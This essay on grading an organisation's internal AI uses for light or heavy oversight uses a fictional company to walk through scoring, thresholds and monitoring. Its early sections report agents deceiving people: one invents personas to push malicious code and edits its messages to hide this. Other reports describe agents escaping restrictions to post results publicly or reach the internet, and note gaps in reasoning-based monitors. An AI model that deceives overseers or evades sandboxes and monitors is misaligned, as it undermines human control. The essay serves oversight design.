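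In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and when someone challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

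A reviewer would probably have graded this use somewhat higher than OpenAI's evaluation because the agents had internet access, but could easily have left it under light oversight. Specialists were running a routine test against a simulated network, and a sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it, but the assumption that agents would use the internet only for their assigned task was wrong. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

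The misconduct began on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test while it ran, so the agent had about three days to act.

AISI urges caution about these results. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so 10 runs out of 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often models misbehave. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. This resembles OpenAI's impossible tasks, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. Better test design would therefore have helped but not solved the problem.

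Keeping experiments short also offers limited protection. In another internal test, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system. The model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website, because the benchmark's instructions said to post there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other teams had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The contents were harmless, but if they had been confidential, OpenAI could not have taken them back.

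### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and treats research differently at each. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

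A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. During development it needs suitable security controls, mainly to protect it from theft and tampering. If a model has High cyber capability, the framework also calls for safeguards against it acting on its own against the company's wishes, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". A prototype that a few researchers use does not clearly qualify as large-scale.

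OpenAI's rules require a Critical model to have safeguards during development too, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Development becomes more worrying as models become more capable. More capable models have a greater need for isolation, but isolation is also less dependable for them because sandboxes are themselves software. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with High cyber capability that can also act independently for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to control every other risk.

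The two levels are still a poor guide to grading individual research uses. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. A company also has to run one of its most dangerous experiments before it knows which level applies, because it learns a model's cyber capability by letting the model attack systems. The sensible solution is to treat an unmeasured model as highly capable until tests show otherwise.

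On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra, a more capable model it was developing, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI says that, without waiting for confirmation, it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It had previously required monitoring only for training and evaluations. It also required its strictest security for any work with Astra and for all other cyber-related research. Some Astra training met the new standard and continued, but many other Astra experiments stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. Partly because of Astra, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

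A strict reader of the framework might object that OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra. OpenAI could answer that it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that it had set stricter requirements for the work that continued. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, set the requirements and decided whether its own work met them, outsiders cannot easily judge which view is right. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would rule out light oversight of frontier training.

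### The September incident

By then a real incident had already tested the stricter controls. On September 20 an agent in a training run found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent ways.

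This use would have received a high grade beforehand, since OpenAI already treated frontier training as some of its riskiest work. The assumption that the isolation had no gaps failed again, even though the company had spent much of the previous two months strengthening it. But this time OpenAI noticed the problem in minutes, compared with 11 days in July. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one agent asking a chatbot for help is a much smaller event than hundreds of agents attacking a company. A group trying to hide might also have been harder to detect. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims.

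Stopping the job took much longer than noticing the problem. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff who cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. In September the work ran about two hours past that limit. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now connects every research job and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The faster halt would save little time if staff again took two hours to decide. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which may be the more useful change.

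OpenAI has also had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment. It reported in October that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. These results are worrying, but they are also the best argument for such tests, because OpenAI was looking for the gaps and could close them before resuming training.

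### A rule for research

The label "research" should not lower a use's grade. Larkfield should grade an experiment as it would any other use, and then reduce the oversight only if all three of these conditions hold:

- **Tested isolation.** Somebody has recently tried to break out of the environment, using a model at least as capable as the one in the experiment, and failed.
- **Limited access.** Few people can use the system, the number of agents has a fixed limit, and they cannot reach the internet, confidential data or other experiments.
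- **Low capability.** Tests with the safeguards off, and with as many agents and as much computing as the experiment will use, show that the system could do little harm if it escaped.

If any condition is in doubt, the reduction in oversight lapses until somebody resolves the doubt. An unexplained alert, a new model or a new connection is enough to create doubt. Under this rule, OpenAI would have moved its cyber evaluation to heavy oversight in May, when staff first saw agents with internet access they should not have had. AISI's test would never have qualified for a reduction, because its agents had open internet access.

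Larkfield must not relax the isolation itself, or it would repeat the mistake of removing a safeguard because it works. It can drop the separate review before each experiment, for instance, but it has to keep the sandbox and keep testing it.

Four invented experiments at Larkfield show how the rule works:

| Experiment | Isolation | Access | Capability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a tiny model to deceive a monitor, so that researchers can practise catching it | Offline computer, tested last month | 2 researchers, 1 agent | Low | Light |
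| The same experiment after someone connects the computer to shared storage | Not tested since the change | 2 researchers, 1 agent | Low | Heavy until tested |
| Asking the public model 5,000 exam questions | No tools or network connection | 3 researchers | Moderate | Light, with no reduction needed |
| Research agents looking for software flaws | Sandbox, never tested with the unreleased model | 8 researchers, up to 400 agents | Not yet measured | Heavy |

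A model that can only answer exam questions from a fixed list would score low even without a reduction. The rule matters for experiments that would otherwise score high.

Safety researchers could fairly complain that the rule gives them little, because much of their most valuable work involves the most capable models, which will almost never meet the third condition. But heavy oversight doesn't have to involve a new review for every experiment. Larkfield could review the sandbox once, along with a maximum number of agents and a list of permitted tools, and let the eight researchers run what they like within those limits. They would need another review only to exceed the limits. Larkfield could also review safety work before other work, as OpenAI did when it moved experiments to its new environments.

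## Scoring a use and setting the threshold

Suppose Larkfield's full list has 300 entries. The company can't debate each one at length, so it needs a quick score that puts most of them clearly above or below a threshold. The scheme below is only an illustration, because nobody has tested whether its six factors, or its threshold of 10 points, reliably separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.

### Six factors

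Larkfield scores each use from 0 to 3 on six factors, so the highest possible total is 18.

| Factor | What it measures | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system could do if it malfunctioned or somebody misused it | It can sort or label text and do little else | It could break into well-defended systems, or nobody has measured what it could do |
| Access | What it can read, change or start | Only what the user types | It can copy or change model weights, training code or monitors |
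| Autonomy | How much it decides before a person looks | A person reads each output before anything happens | It plans its own work for hours with nobody looking |
| Reach | How many people use it, or how many agents run at once | Fewer than 10 people and a single agent | At least 1,000 people or 100 agents |
| Irreversibility | How hard the worst likely outcome is to undo | Staff can fix it in minutes | Nobody can undo it at any price |
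| Missing safeguards | Which of the public model's safeguards are off | None | Refusal training, or the filters against dangerous misuse |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contains similar factors, including access to sensitive data, whether an agent can change data or only read it, how easily people can reverse its actions, and how much it decides for itself. IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse from those that make one more likely. Access to outside systems is in both groups because an agent that browses the web can do damage there and can also pick up malicious instructions.

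Larkfield's five uses score as follows:

| Use | Capability | Access | Autonomy | Reach | Irreversibility | Missing safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes assistant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Research agents | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Contractor interface | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Key-rotation agent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

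The notes assistant and the coding agent run on the same public model but score differently on capability. Larkfield takes off a point when a model has no tools, because a person would have to carry out whatever it suggested. The contractor interface loses a point for the same reason, although it uses the same unreleased model as the research agents.

Nobody watches the key-rotation agent, but it scores only 1 on autonomy because it follows a fixed procedure. The research agents score 3 on reach because up to 400 run at once, although only eight people use them. They score 1 on access on the assumption that the sandbox works. After OpenAI's experience in July, a cautious grader might give them 3 instead, which would raise their total to 16 but not change the decision.

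Irreversibility is easy to underestimate because staff may be able to reverse an action but not its consequences. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its IT support tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of the tickets, including password resets, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible. But if the agent gave an impostor a new password, staff could reset it again but could not take back whatever the impostor had copied before the next audit.

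Even careful graders will disagree by a point or so. Larkfield can discard bad ratings and retrain the model at some expense, so it gave the contractor interface a 2 for irreversibility. One grader might prefer a 3 because nobody can withdraw a dangerous answer once someone has read it. Another might think such answers too unlikely to count and give it a 1, which would lower the total to 9.

### Why the total misses the key-rotation agent

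If Larkfield requires heavy oversight at 10 points or more, the coding agent, the research agents and the contractor interface all get it. The notes assistant rightly gets light oversight, but so does the key-rotation agent, even though it can expose the company's most valuable asset and its owner left in May.

Key rotation can go badly wrong even without AI. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, replaced the credentials for a storage service, sent the new ones to a development system by mistake, and then deleted the old ones. For 67 minutes, all attempts to write data to the service and about 35% of attempts to read it failed. Several other Cloudflare products that relied on the service also failed. Cloudflare lost no data and ended the outage by sending the credentials to the right place. But if Larkfield's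 agent leaked a key and somebody copied the weights, issuing a new key would not get them back.

The agent falls below the threshold because a total lets low scores offset high ones. Its scores of 0 on reach and missing safeguards lower the total, but they don't make stolen weights less valuable. Any use that scores 3 on both access and irreversibility falls short of 10 if its other four scores add up to 3 or less, which happens in 35 of the 256 possible combinations of those four scores. One would expect these combinations for a small, routine, automated tool with dangerous access.

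Adding scores does make sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same amount. Risk is the probability of a harm times its size, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a shipping-safety table that adds a frequency score from 1 to 7 to a severity score from 1 to 4, and the total can stand for the logarithm of the risk. Larkfield's points aren't calibrated this way. Going from 2 to 3 on access might make the worst outcome a thousand times as severe, while going from 2 to 3 on reach might only triple the number of people affected.

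Multiplying the six scores would be worse, because a single 0 would make the result 0. Of the five uses, only the research agents would score above 0. Larkfield could instead redefine reach to include every system that depends on a use, as the Cloudflare outage suggests, and that would probably bring the key-rotation agent above the line. This would be a sensible improvement, but another use with dangerous access would eventually fall below the line because of a low score on a different factor.

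The better solution is to give heavy oversight to any use that scores 3 on both access and irreversibility, whatever its total score. Low autonomy or few users may make a disaster less likely, but they do little to limit its size. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats the purpose of a bank's model in much the same way.

Medical regulation has stricter and looser versions of this idea. The US FDA's non-binding *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) advises medical device manufacturers on whether to submit basic or enhanced documentation for their software. Manufacturers normally decide by assessing the risk, but the FDA recommends enhanced documentation for certain types of device, including those that test donated blood for infections. It generally recommends the same for its highest-risk class of devices, though manufacturers of those devices may explain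 in detail why basic documentation is enough.

Larkfield could copy both versions. The condition on access and irreversibility should have no exceptions, and neither should the ability to switch off a monitor, which already counts as a 3 for access. For a condition such as access to personnel records, Larkfield could presume that a use needs heavy oversight and let its owner argue otherwise to somebody outside the team. The list of conditions should stay short, because if every department adds its own, nearly every use will meet at least one.

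### The case against risk scores

Many organisations grade risks with a matrix, a grid that gives a rating such as low, medium or high to each combination of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings because they interpret categories such as "severe" differently. Cox concluded that an organisation cannot allocate its resources effectively using these ratings alone.

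The most damaging criticism is that a risk matrix can do worse than guesswork when severe hazards are rare and common ones are mild. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes a simple matrix that Cox used to prove this. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated medium because its severity is high, although its risk is only 0.035, a quarter as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells another of Cox's examples, in which grading under a US military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

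Scores for AI uses can have the same problem, because a sensible organisation gives dangerous access to few people and harmless tools to many. At Larkfield, the contractor interface has the most users and no access to company systems, while the key-rotation agent has some of the most dangerous access and no users. Larkfield's scheme rates the rare, severe hazard too low, which is the opposite of the error in Cox's example. In both cases, the scores do not combine the way the risks do.

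Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer, and the matrix's "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox would have predicted. But every real infection the matrix rated medium was still riskier than every one it rated low. The researchers found the reversal only after they added four invented data points that fit the pattern in the real ones. They advised people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

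Defenders of risk scores reply that the scores are for screening. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the risk matrix a coarse tool, and notes that when each band is ten times the one below it, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. It recommends using a matrix early to find issues that need detailed analysis, and advises against relying on one alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

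This is a good reply for a two-level scheme like Larkfield's, where it doesn't matter whether the research agents are riskier than the coding agent because both get heavy oversight. But a screening test has to be much better at avoiding missed dangers than false alarms, since a use that scores too high gets a closer look and one that scores too low does not. Scores are therefore acceptable for screening only if the organisation adds overriding conditions and checks some of the uses it screened out.

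A more practical remedy for the interpretation problem Cox raises is to define each score by something that somebody can check. For example, "access: 3" could mean that the agent's account can change any of the items on a named list, which somebody can confirm by checking the account. A team can argue indefinitely about a definition such as "serious access".

### What heavy oversight is worth

So far the threshold of 10 has no justification. To find one, Larkfield can compare what heavy oversight costs with the harm it prevents. Heavy oversight is worth its price when

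yearly probability of serious harm × loss × share prevented > yearly cost.

The share prevented is the fraction of the expected harm that heavy oversight would prevent but light oversight would not. The loss should include harm to people outside the company. Otherwise Larkfield would spend too little on preventing disasters that mostly hurt others, especially disasters too large for it ever to pay for.

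Take the coding agent. Larkfield expects it to introduce about eight serious flaws a year that the tests miss, but engineers will find and fix nearly all of them before they do much damage. The serious harm here is a flaw that spoils the next model and goes unnoticed until customers depend on it. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year, the loss would be $500 million, and heavy oversight would prevent 60% of the expected harm. The yearly benefit is then

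1/1,000 × $500 million × 60% = $300,000.

If heavy oversight costs $200,000 a year, including the cost of delays, it is worth having. But if the probability is 1 in 10,000, Larkfield would spend $200,000 for a benefit of only $30,000. The benefit equals the cost at a probability of 1 in 1,500, which is $200,000 divided by $300 million (60% of the loss).

The formula also helps to explain why the key-rotation agent deserves an overriding condition. Uses with dangerous access and little activity are often cheap to oversee. This agent runs only 52 times a year, so an engineer could check every run for perhaps $20,000. If the loss and the share prevented were the same as for the coding agent, the checks would be worth paying for at any probability above 1 in 15,000.

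Larkfield could do this calculation for about 20 uses with a range of scores, instead of all 300, and see where the answer changes. Suppose heavy oversight is clearly worthwhile for nearly every use that scores 12 or more, and clearly not worthwhile for nearly every use that scores 9 or less. For uses that score 10 or 11, the answer depends on which plausible probability Larkfield chooses, as it does for the coding agent. A threshold of 10 would then give heavy oversight to all the doubtful cases. Larkfield should repeat the exercise when the cost of oversight changes or its models become more capable, because either could change the right threshold.

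### When nobody knows the probability

Larkfield cannot learn from its own experience whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If 40 similar uses ran for a year without serious harm, the yearly probability for each could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a probability of 1 in 1,500, Larkfield would need about 4,500 use-years without serious harm. With 40 uses, that would take more than a century, and the models would change at least once a year.

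Other industries do work with very small probabilities. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite the US aviation standard, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They want AI developers eventually to set similar limits on risk, calculated as probability times severity. Until that is practical, they suggest limiting the probability of a specified scenario, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A developer would then not have to put a monetary value on the damage, but would still have to estimate the probability. Campos and colleagues propose getting estimates from expert panels and tying them to tests of what a model can do. This is probably worth doing for a frontier model, but it would be far too slow and expensive for 300 internal uses.

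One alternative is to leave a buffer by setting the threshold below the best estimate, as auditors do with performance materiality. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes using safety margins when the company decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. A buffer protects against small scoring errors, but nobody can say how wide it should be, and it is an inefficient way to correct a large error. Suppose 25 of Larkfield's uses score 10 or more and another 35 score 8 or 9. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 would catch the key-rotation agent, but it would also raise the number of uses under heavy oversight from 25 to 60.

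Larkfield could also ignore probability for certain uses and ask only whether the worst credible outcome would be intolerable. The overriding condition does this, and so does OpenAI when it treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. But an imaginative reviewer can invent a catastrophe for any use. For example, a meeting summary could leave out the word "not" and lead somebody to ship a dangerous model. The FDA deals with this problem by considering only "probable" risks of death or serious injury, a word it chose to exclude purely hypothetical risks. Larkfield could similarly count only worst cases that need no more than one unlikely event after the initial failure. It should not use the legal definitions of catastrophe as its test, because they would exclude nearly everything on the list.

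A simpler method is to set the threshold by reviewer capacity. If Larkfield's reviewers can properly handle 25 uses, it can rank its uses and give heavy oversight to the top 25. Nobody needs to estimate a probability, and the reviewers never have more work than they can do. But the threshold then depends on the staffing budget rather than on risk. If 60 uses need heavy oversight, 35 of them will not get it, and their grades will make them look safe.

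From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its software generated about possible money laundering to what its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). In 2009 the bank's own anti-money-laundering officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". When the bank investigated small samples of transactions that hadn't triggered alerts because of these limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and in some cases as many as 80%.

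The bank stopped the tests instead of hiring more staff or lowering its thresholds. Officials hid the limits from its regulator, whose examiner had repeatedly warned against basing them on staffing. When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. In 2018 its parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty. The US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

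The prosecutors' account contains admissions that the bank made to settle a criminal case, so it is reliable about what happened but is weak evidence about banks that handle limited capacity honestly. Any organisation with a fixed number of reviewers has to put off some work. U.S. Bank's worst decisions were to treat its capacity limit as if it reflected risk, and to stop the tests that were showing that it did not.

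Larkfield should therefore use the cost comparison to set its threshold, put it at the low end of the doubtful range, and add a few worst-case conditions. Reviewer capacity should affect when a use can start, but not its grade. If 30 uses score 10 or more and the reviewers can handle 25, the other five should wait or lose the access that raised their scores. Managers will then see a queue, which gives them a much clearer reason to hire another reviewer than they would have if the five uses were given misleadingly low grades.

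### Scoring before or after safeguards

Larkfield should choose the level of oversight based on inherent risk, before counting safeguards. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake in the merging-agent example. The FDA has the same rule for medical software, whose manufacturers should assess the risk of death or serious injury before they apply any controls.

The rule is hard to apply because almost any fact about a system can count as a safeguard. For example, the notes assistant has no access to the payroll system, and the public model refuses to help build weapons. If Larkfield ignored every such fact, it would have to assess each model as if it had no restrictions and access to everything, and all 300 uses would get nearly the same score.

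A workable test is whether the safeguard would remain in place under light oversight. The public model's refusal training would remain, because it is part of the model. Larkfield's scheme can therefore add points when a team removes the normal protections, though it never subtracts points for extra ones. The engineer who checks each of the coding agent's changes would probably not remain, because light oversight wouldn't include those checks, so Larkfield should ignore the engineer when it scores the agent.

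Removing a permission is a legitimate way to lower a score. If Larkfield took away the coding agent's ability to merge changes into training code, the agent's access score might fall from 3 to 2 and its irreversibility score from 2 to 1. Its total would then be 9, which would place it under light oversight. Instructing the agent not to touch the training code would not change its score, because it would still be able to merge changes. IMDA likewise prefers controls built into a system to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions.

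IMDA's example of a payroll agent shows how much design can reduce the risk from an agent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps salaries and bank details inside secure hardware and gives the agent only reference codes. The hardware also blocks any payment above a ceiling that the human resources director sets before each monthly run. The agent never receives the salaries and so cannot leak them, which means it should score low for access to personal data. It can still start payments, so it should keep the points for that.

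The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* strictly limits the credit it gives for safeguards. It adds up points from 65 questions about the risks of automating a government decision, to a maximum of 169. Another 41 questions about consultation and safeguards are worth up to 77 points. A project that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points has its risk score cut by 15%, and any other project gets no reduction. A project with 100 risk points would stay at 100 with 61 safeguard points and drop to 85 with 62. Because the reduction is limited to 15%, safeguards alone can't make a very risky project look harmless. But the sudden drop gives a team with 61 points a strong incentive to claim one more safeguard.

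A team with excellent safeguards may fairly complain that scoring on inherent risk gives it no credit for them. Safeguards should count when Larkfield decides whether to allow the use at all, because that decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not deploy a model if its residual risk is above an acceptable level. Campos and colleagues would link the two assessments by requiring safeguards to reach a matching level once a measure of risk reaches a set level, and stopping development until they do. Larkfield could similarly allow its research agents to run because their sandbox is good, but it should not stop checking them for that reason.

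### When the threshold is too low

Setting the threshold at 6 or 7 would spread Larkfield's reviewers more thinly, so it may not be safer, even though missed dangers are worse than unnecessary reviews. Suppose hurried reviews prevent only 20% of the harm from the coding agent instead of 60%. The yearly benefit of overseeing the agent then falls from $300,000 to $100,000. If heavy oversight still costs $200,000, it costs more than it saves, even for a use that clearly needed it.

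Reviewers also get tired and begin to approve things automatically. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, since few rejections and very quick decisions may mean they are no longer really checking. Neither measure is conclusive. A reviewer may reject almost nothing because almost nothing is wrong, as one would expect if the threshold were too low.

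Some companies have designed their approval rules to reduce approval fatigue. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact outside websites, according to IMDA. Tencent lets users or their organisations loosen these rules for lower-risk projects, such as prototypes with no access to live systems. This suggests that engineers struggle to keep up with constant approvals, although it doesn't measure how much more carefully they check when there are fewer. It also lets users decide which projects are lower-risk, and they have an incentive to apply that label too widely because it means fewer approvals.

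Staff who consider the process pointless may also avoid it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know how a risk matrix works may, consciously or not, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. It also warns that analysts can make a risk look smaller by splitting one possible accident into several. These are practitioners' warnings. The best measurements come from banks, which slowed their growth as they approached regulatory thresholds. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI teams understate their scores or leave uses off the list.

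Hiding a use could do more harm than giving it a low grade, because a hidden use does not get even light oversight. If a threshold of 6 leads even a few teams to stop reporting their tools, Larkfield may know less about its riskiest uses than it did with a threshold of 10. Larkfield can make hiding less tempting by making a new entry take only a few minutes and by telling teams in advance which permissions would put them over the threshold.

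Larkfield should also be willing to raise the threshold. If two years of reviews of uses that score 10 or 11 have never led to a change, those reviews may be a waste of time. Before raising the threshold to 12, Larkfield should have somebody with plenty of time repeat a few of them, because the original reviewers may have been too exhausted to find problems.

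## What oversight each level receives

Suppose Larkfield's scores and its overriding condition put 26 of its 300 uses under heavy oversight, including the coding agent, the research agents, the contractor interface and the key-rotation agent. The other 274, including the notes assistant, get light oversight. The grading is worth doing only if Larkfield treats the two groups differently.

### Light oversight

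A use under light oversight needs an entry in the list, basic logs and monitoring for changes. When a model turns out to have a fault, the security team can find in the entries which uses to check and whom to call. The owner has little to do except keep the entry accurate and answer questions.

Basic logs record who started the system, which version of the model ran, which tools it called and what it changed. Nobody reads them routinely, but staff need them to work out what happened after something goes wrong, so Larkfield has to keep them until somebody is likely to have noticed the problem. Thirty days is probably enough time to notice a garbled meeting summary, but not to notice that an assistant has been copying salary files into a shared folder.

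Logging also needs its own switch, so that nobody can turn off a filter and its logs together, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

Software can watch for changes automatically, for example by alerting the owner when an account gains a permission or starts calling a different model. If each entry takes half an hour a year, all 274 uses would take about 137 hours, which is less than a month's work for one person.

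### What heavy oversight adds

| Measure | What it is for | What a use gets under light oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | To cap the damage a failure could do | Ordinary company permissions |
| Review before use starts | To find problems before anybody depends on the system | A new entry in the list |
| Close monitoring | To notice trouble while staff can still limit it | Logs that staff read after an incident |
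| Authority to stop | To make sure that a warning leads to action | An owner who can switch the system off |
| Written safety case | To set out the reasons for running the system so that others can test them | Nothing |
| Independent checking | To find mistakes the team has missed | An occasional spot check |

Limits on access are the most dependable of these measures because they work even when nobody is paying attention. If the coding agent cannot edit the tests that its changes must pass, reviewers don't have to watch for such edits. But an agent with fewer permissions is less useful, so the team that runs it will usually want it to have more.

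Before an AI use starts, a reviewer should ask whether the job needs AI at all, whether the system needs everything it can reach, and who would notice if it failed. Key rotation may not need AI, because the agent replaces the same keys in the same order every Sunday. An ordinary script could do that without any risk of misreading an instruction. Larkfield would then have one fewer AI use to oversee, although it would still have to maintain the script.

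Monitoring should cover the resources a system uses as well as what it writes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends four safeguards for developers that use AI agents for much of their research. One is a reliable way to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. The paper also recommends that developers continue to understand how their systems are trained and tested as those processes become automated. That is a good reason for Larkfield's engineers to keep reading some of the coding agent's work even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

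Someone other than the owner needs the authority to stop a use, because the owner has work that depends on it. Staff also need a deadline for deciding, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's Control Room acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into their own program. OpenAI designed it to halt the models' output if Control Room itself fails. A fault in the safety system can therefore interrupt research, which is reasonable for frontier experiments but would be excessive for a notes assistant.

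### The written safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because each argument is specific to a context, safety cases are well suited to grading uses of a model, which may be safe for one job and unsafe for another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and notes that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

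In the safety case for its coding agent, Larkfield might claim that the agent is very unlikely to put a serious flaw into the next model that nobody finds before release. Three facts would support the claim: the agent cannot change the tests, engineers read its riskiest changes, and a separate team examines each new model before customers get it. Each fact needs evidence. To test the second, Larkfield could plant 20 flaws among the agent's changes and count how many the engineers catch. If they catch 19, that is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers who miss one flaw in five on average would still catch at least 19 about 7% of the time. Larkfield should also list anything that would invalidate the case, such as the agent gaining access to the tests.

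The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe enough, and a long document full of evidence can look more conclusive than it is. OpenAI treats safety cases for frontier training as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. An imperfect case is still useful because it gives a sceptical colleague specific assumptions to challenge. Larkfield could ask for a full safety case for the coding agent and the research agents, and a single page for most other uses under heavy oversight.

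### What the five uses receive

| Use | Level | Limits on access | Monitoring and stopping | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes assistant | Light | Transcripts only | Basic logs | Entry in the list |
| Coding agent | Heavy | Cannot change tests, monitors or its own permissions | Automated monitor on every session; on-call staff can freeze all merges | Engineers read the riskiest changes; full safety case |
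| Research agents | Heavy | Tested sandbox, no internet, at most 400 agents | Automated monitor on every action; the job stops if an agent gets online | One review covers all experiments within these limits; full safety case |
| Contractor interface | Heavy | Misuse filters on unless a task needs them off | Logging that does not depend on the filters; staff read flagged conversations | A named owner; checks on how the outside firms vet people |
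| Key-rotation agent | Heavy | Can replace keys but cannot open the store of weights | An engineer checks every run | A new owner; a decision on whether to replace it with a script |

Staff should not stop the key-rotation agent at an arbitrary moment. If it has deleted the old key before the new one works, stopping it could lock everyone out of the store. The agent should therefore leave the old key in place until the engineer confirms that the new one works.

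Perhaps only 60 of the 2,000 contractors who use the contractor interface need the filters off, because their job is to look for harmful answers. If Larkfield gave the two groups separate entries, the large group would score 7 and the small one at most 9, so both would drop to light oversight. Some reduction is fair for the large group, since restoring its filters removes a real danger. But given how Anthropic's gap arose, Larkfield should keep the interface in one entry until someone has tested that only those 60 accounts lack filters.

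### When the measures do not match the grade

An organisation can give a use a high grade without changing how it oversees that use. This could easily happen with the coding agent. Larkfield might assign an engineer to read everything the agent merges, but at ten minutes each, 300 changes a week would take 50 hours. The engineer would have to skim, and the agent wouldn't get the heavy oversight its grade calls for. Larkfield would do better to have engineers read the changes that affect how it selects training data or scores a model's answers, plus a random 5% of the rest. If 60 changes a week are in those areas, the reading would take about 12 hours.

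One way to find such cases is to ask the owner which measures would end if the grade fell to light. If the owner cannot name any, the use is already getting light oversight.

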